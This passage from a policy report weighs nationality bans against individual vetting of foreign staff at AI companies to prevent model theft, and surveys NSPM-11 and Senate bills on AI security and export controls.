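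In the earlier example, a company has 500 Chinese employees, one of whom will steal something important. A ban excludes all 500, while a check with the error rates above excludes about 26 and misses the thief one time in ten. The ban excludes about 474 more people to prevent an average of 0.1 more thefts. If each exclusion costs the company $1 million in lost work, the ban is better only if a theft would do more than about $4.7 billion of harm. This calculation leaves out the smaller risk from the replacements.

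If the check catches only 30% of thieves, the figure falls to about $680 million.

A nationality ban could still apply to only the highest tier. It would then exclude perhaps a few dozen people from one kind of work, and the company could keep the rest. A company that adopted such a ban without a legal requirement would risk a discrimination claim, so the government would probably have to impose it.

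The national laboratories outside the weapons programme already use graded review, which the Department of Energy calls a "risk-based review and approval process". Neither its supporters nor its critics can show how often the reviewers are right.

### What the government has done

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) a week before the order against Anthropic. It directs the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six kinds of help the partnerships may include. The memorandum does not require the agencies to offer this help or the companies to accept it, and sets no rule about foreign staff.

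The agencies had 120 days, until early October 2026. They don't seem to have announced a vetting programme for AI companies since then, although such partnerships could exist without public notice.

Government help could fill the largest gap in private vetting, because agencies have records that companies cannot see. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. A company would find it hard to ignore a negative recommendation, even an unexplained one, so officials would in practice decide who could work on its models. Some companies may not want officials to have that power. The Pentagon, one of the four bodies that would run the partnerships, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the memorandum came out.

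Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the memorandum nor the executive order of the same month mentioned export controls, which became a large part of the debate within weeks. A company could therefore accept the government's help, vet everyone thoroughly and still receive a letter barring its foreign staff from a model.

The bill in Congress closest to this subject is the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025. It would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced models from theft and sabotage. The guidance would cover model weights, insider threats and counterintelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection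 for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that the NSA would have to consult BIS, among others, and publish unclassified versions of two reports to Congress. The guidance could give companies a common standard for vetting staff, including non-citizens if the NSA chose to address them.

IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes four more bills that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026. Two could indirectly affect foreign staff at AI companies, though none of the four deals with vetting there. One would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service, who might help it understand licence applications for AI work. The other would extend the time limit for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, which would give companies a reason to keep their access records and model logs for at least that long.
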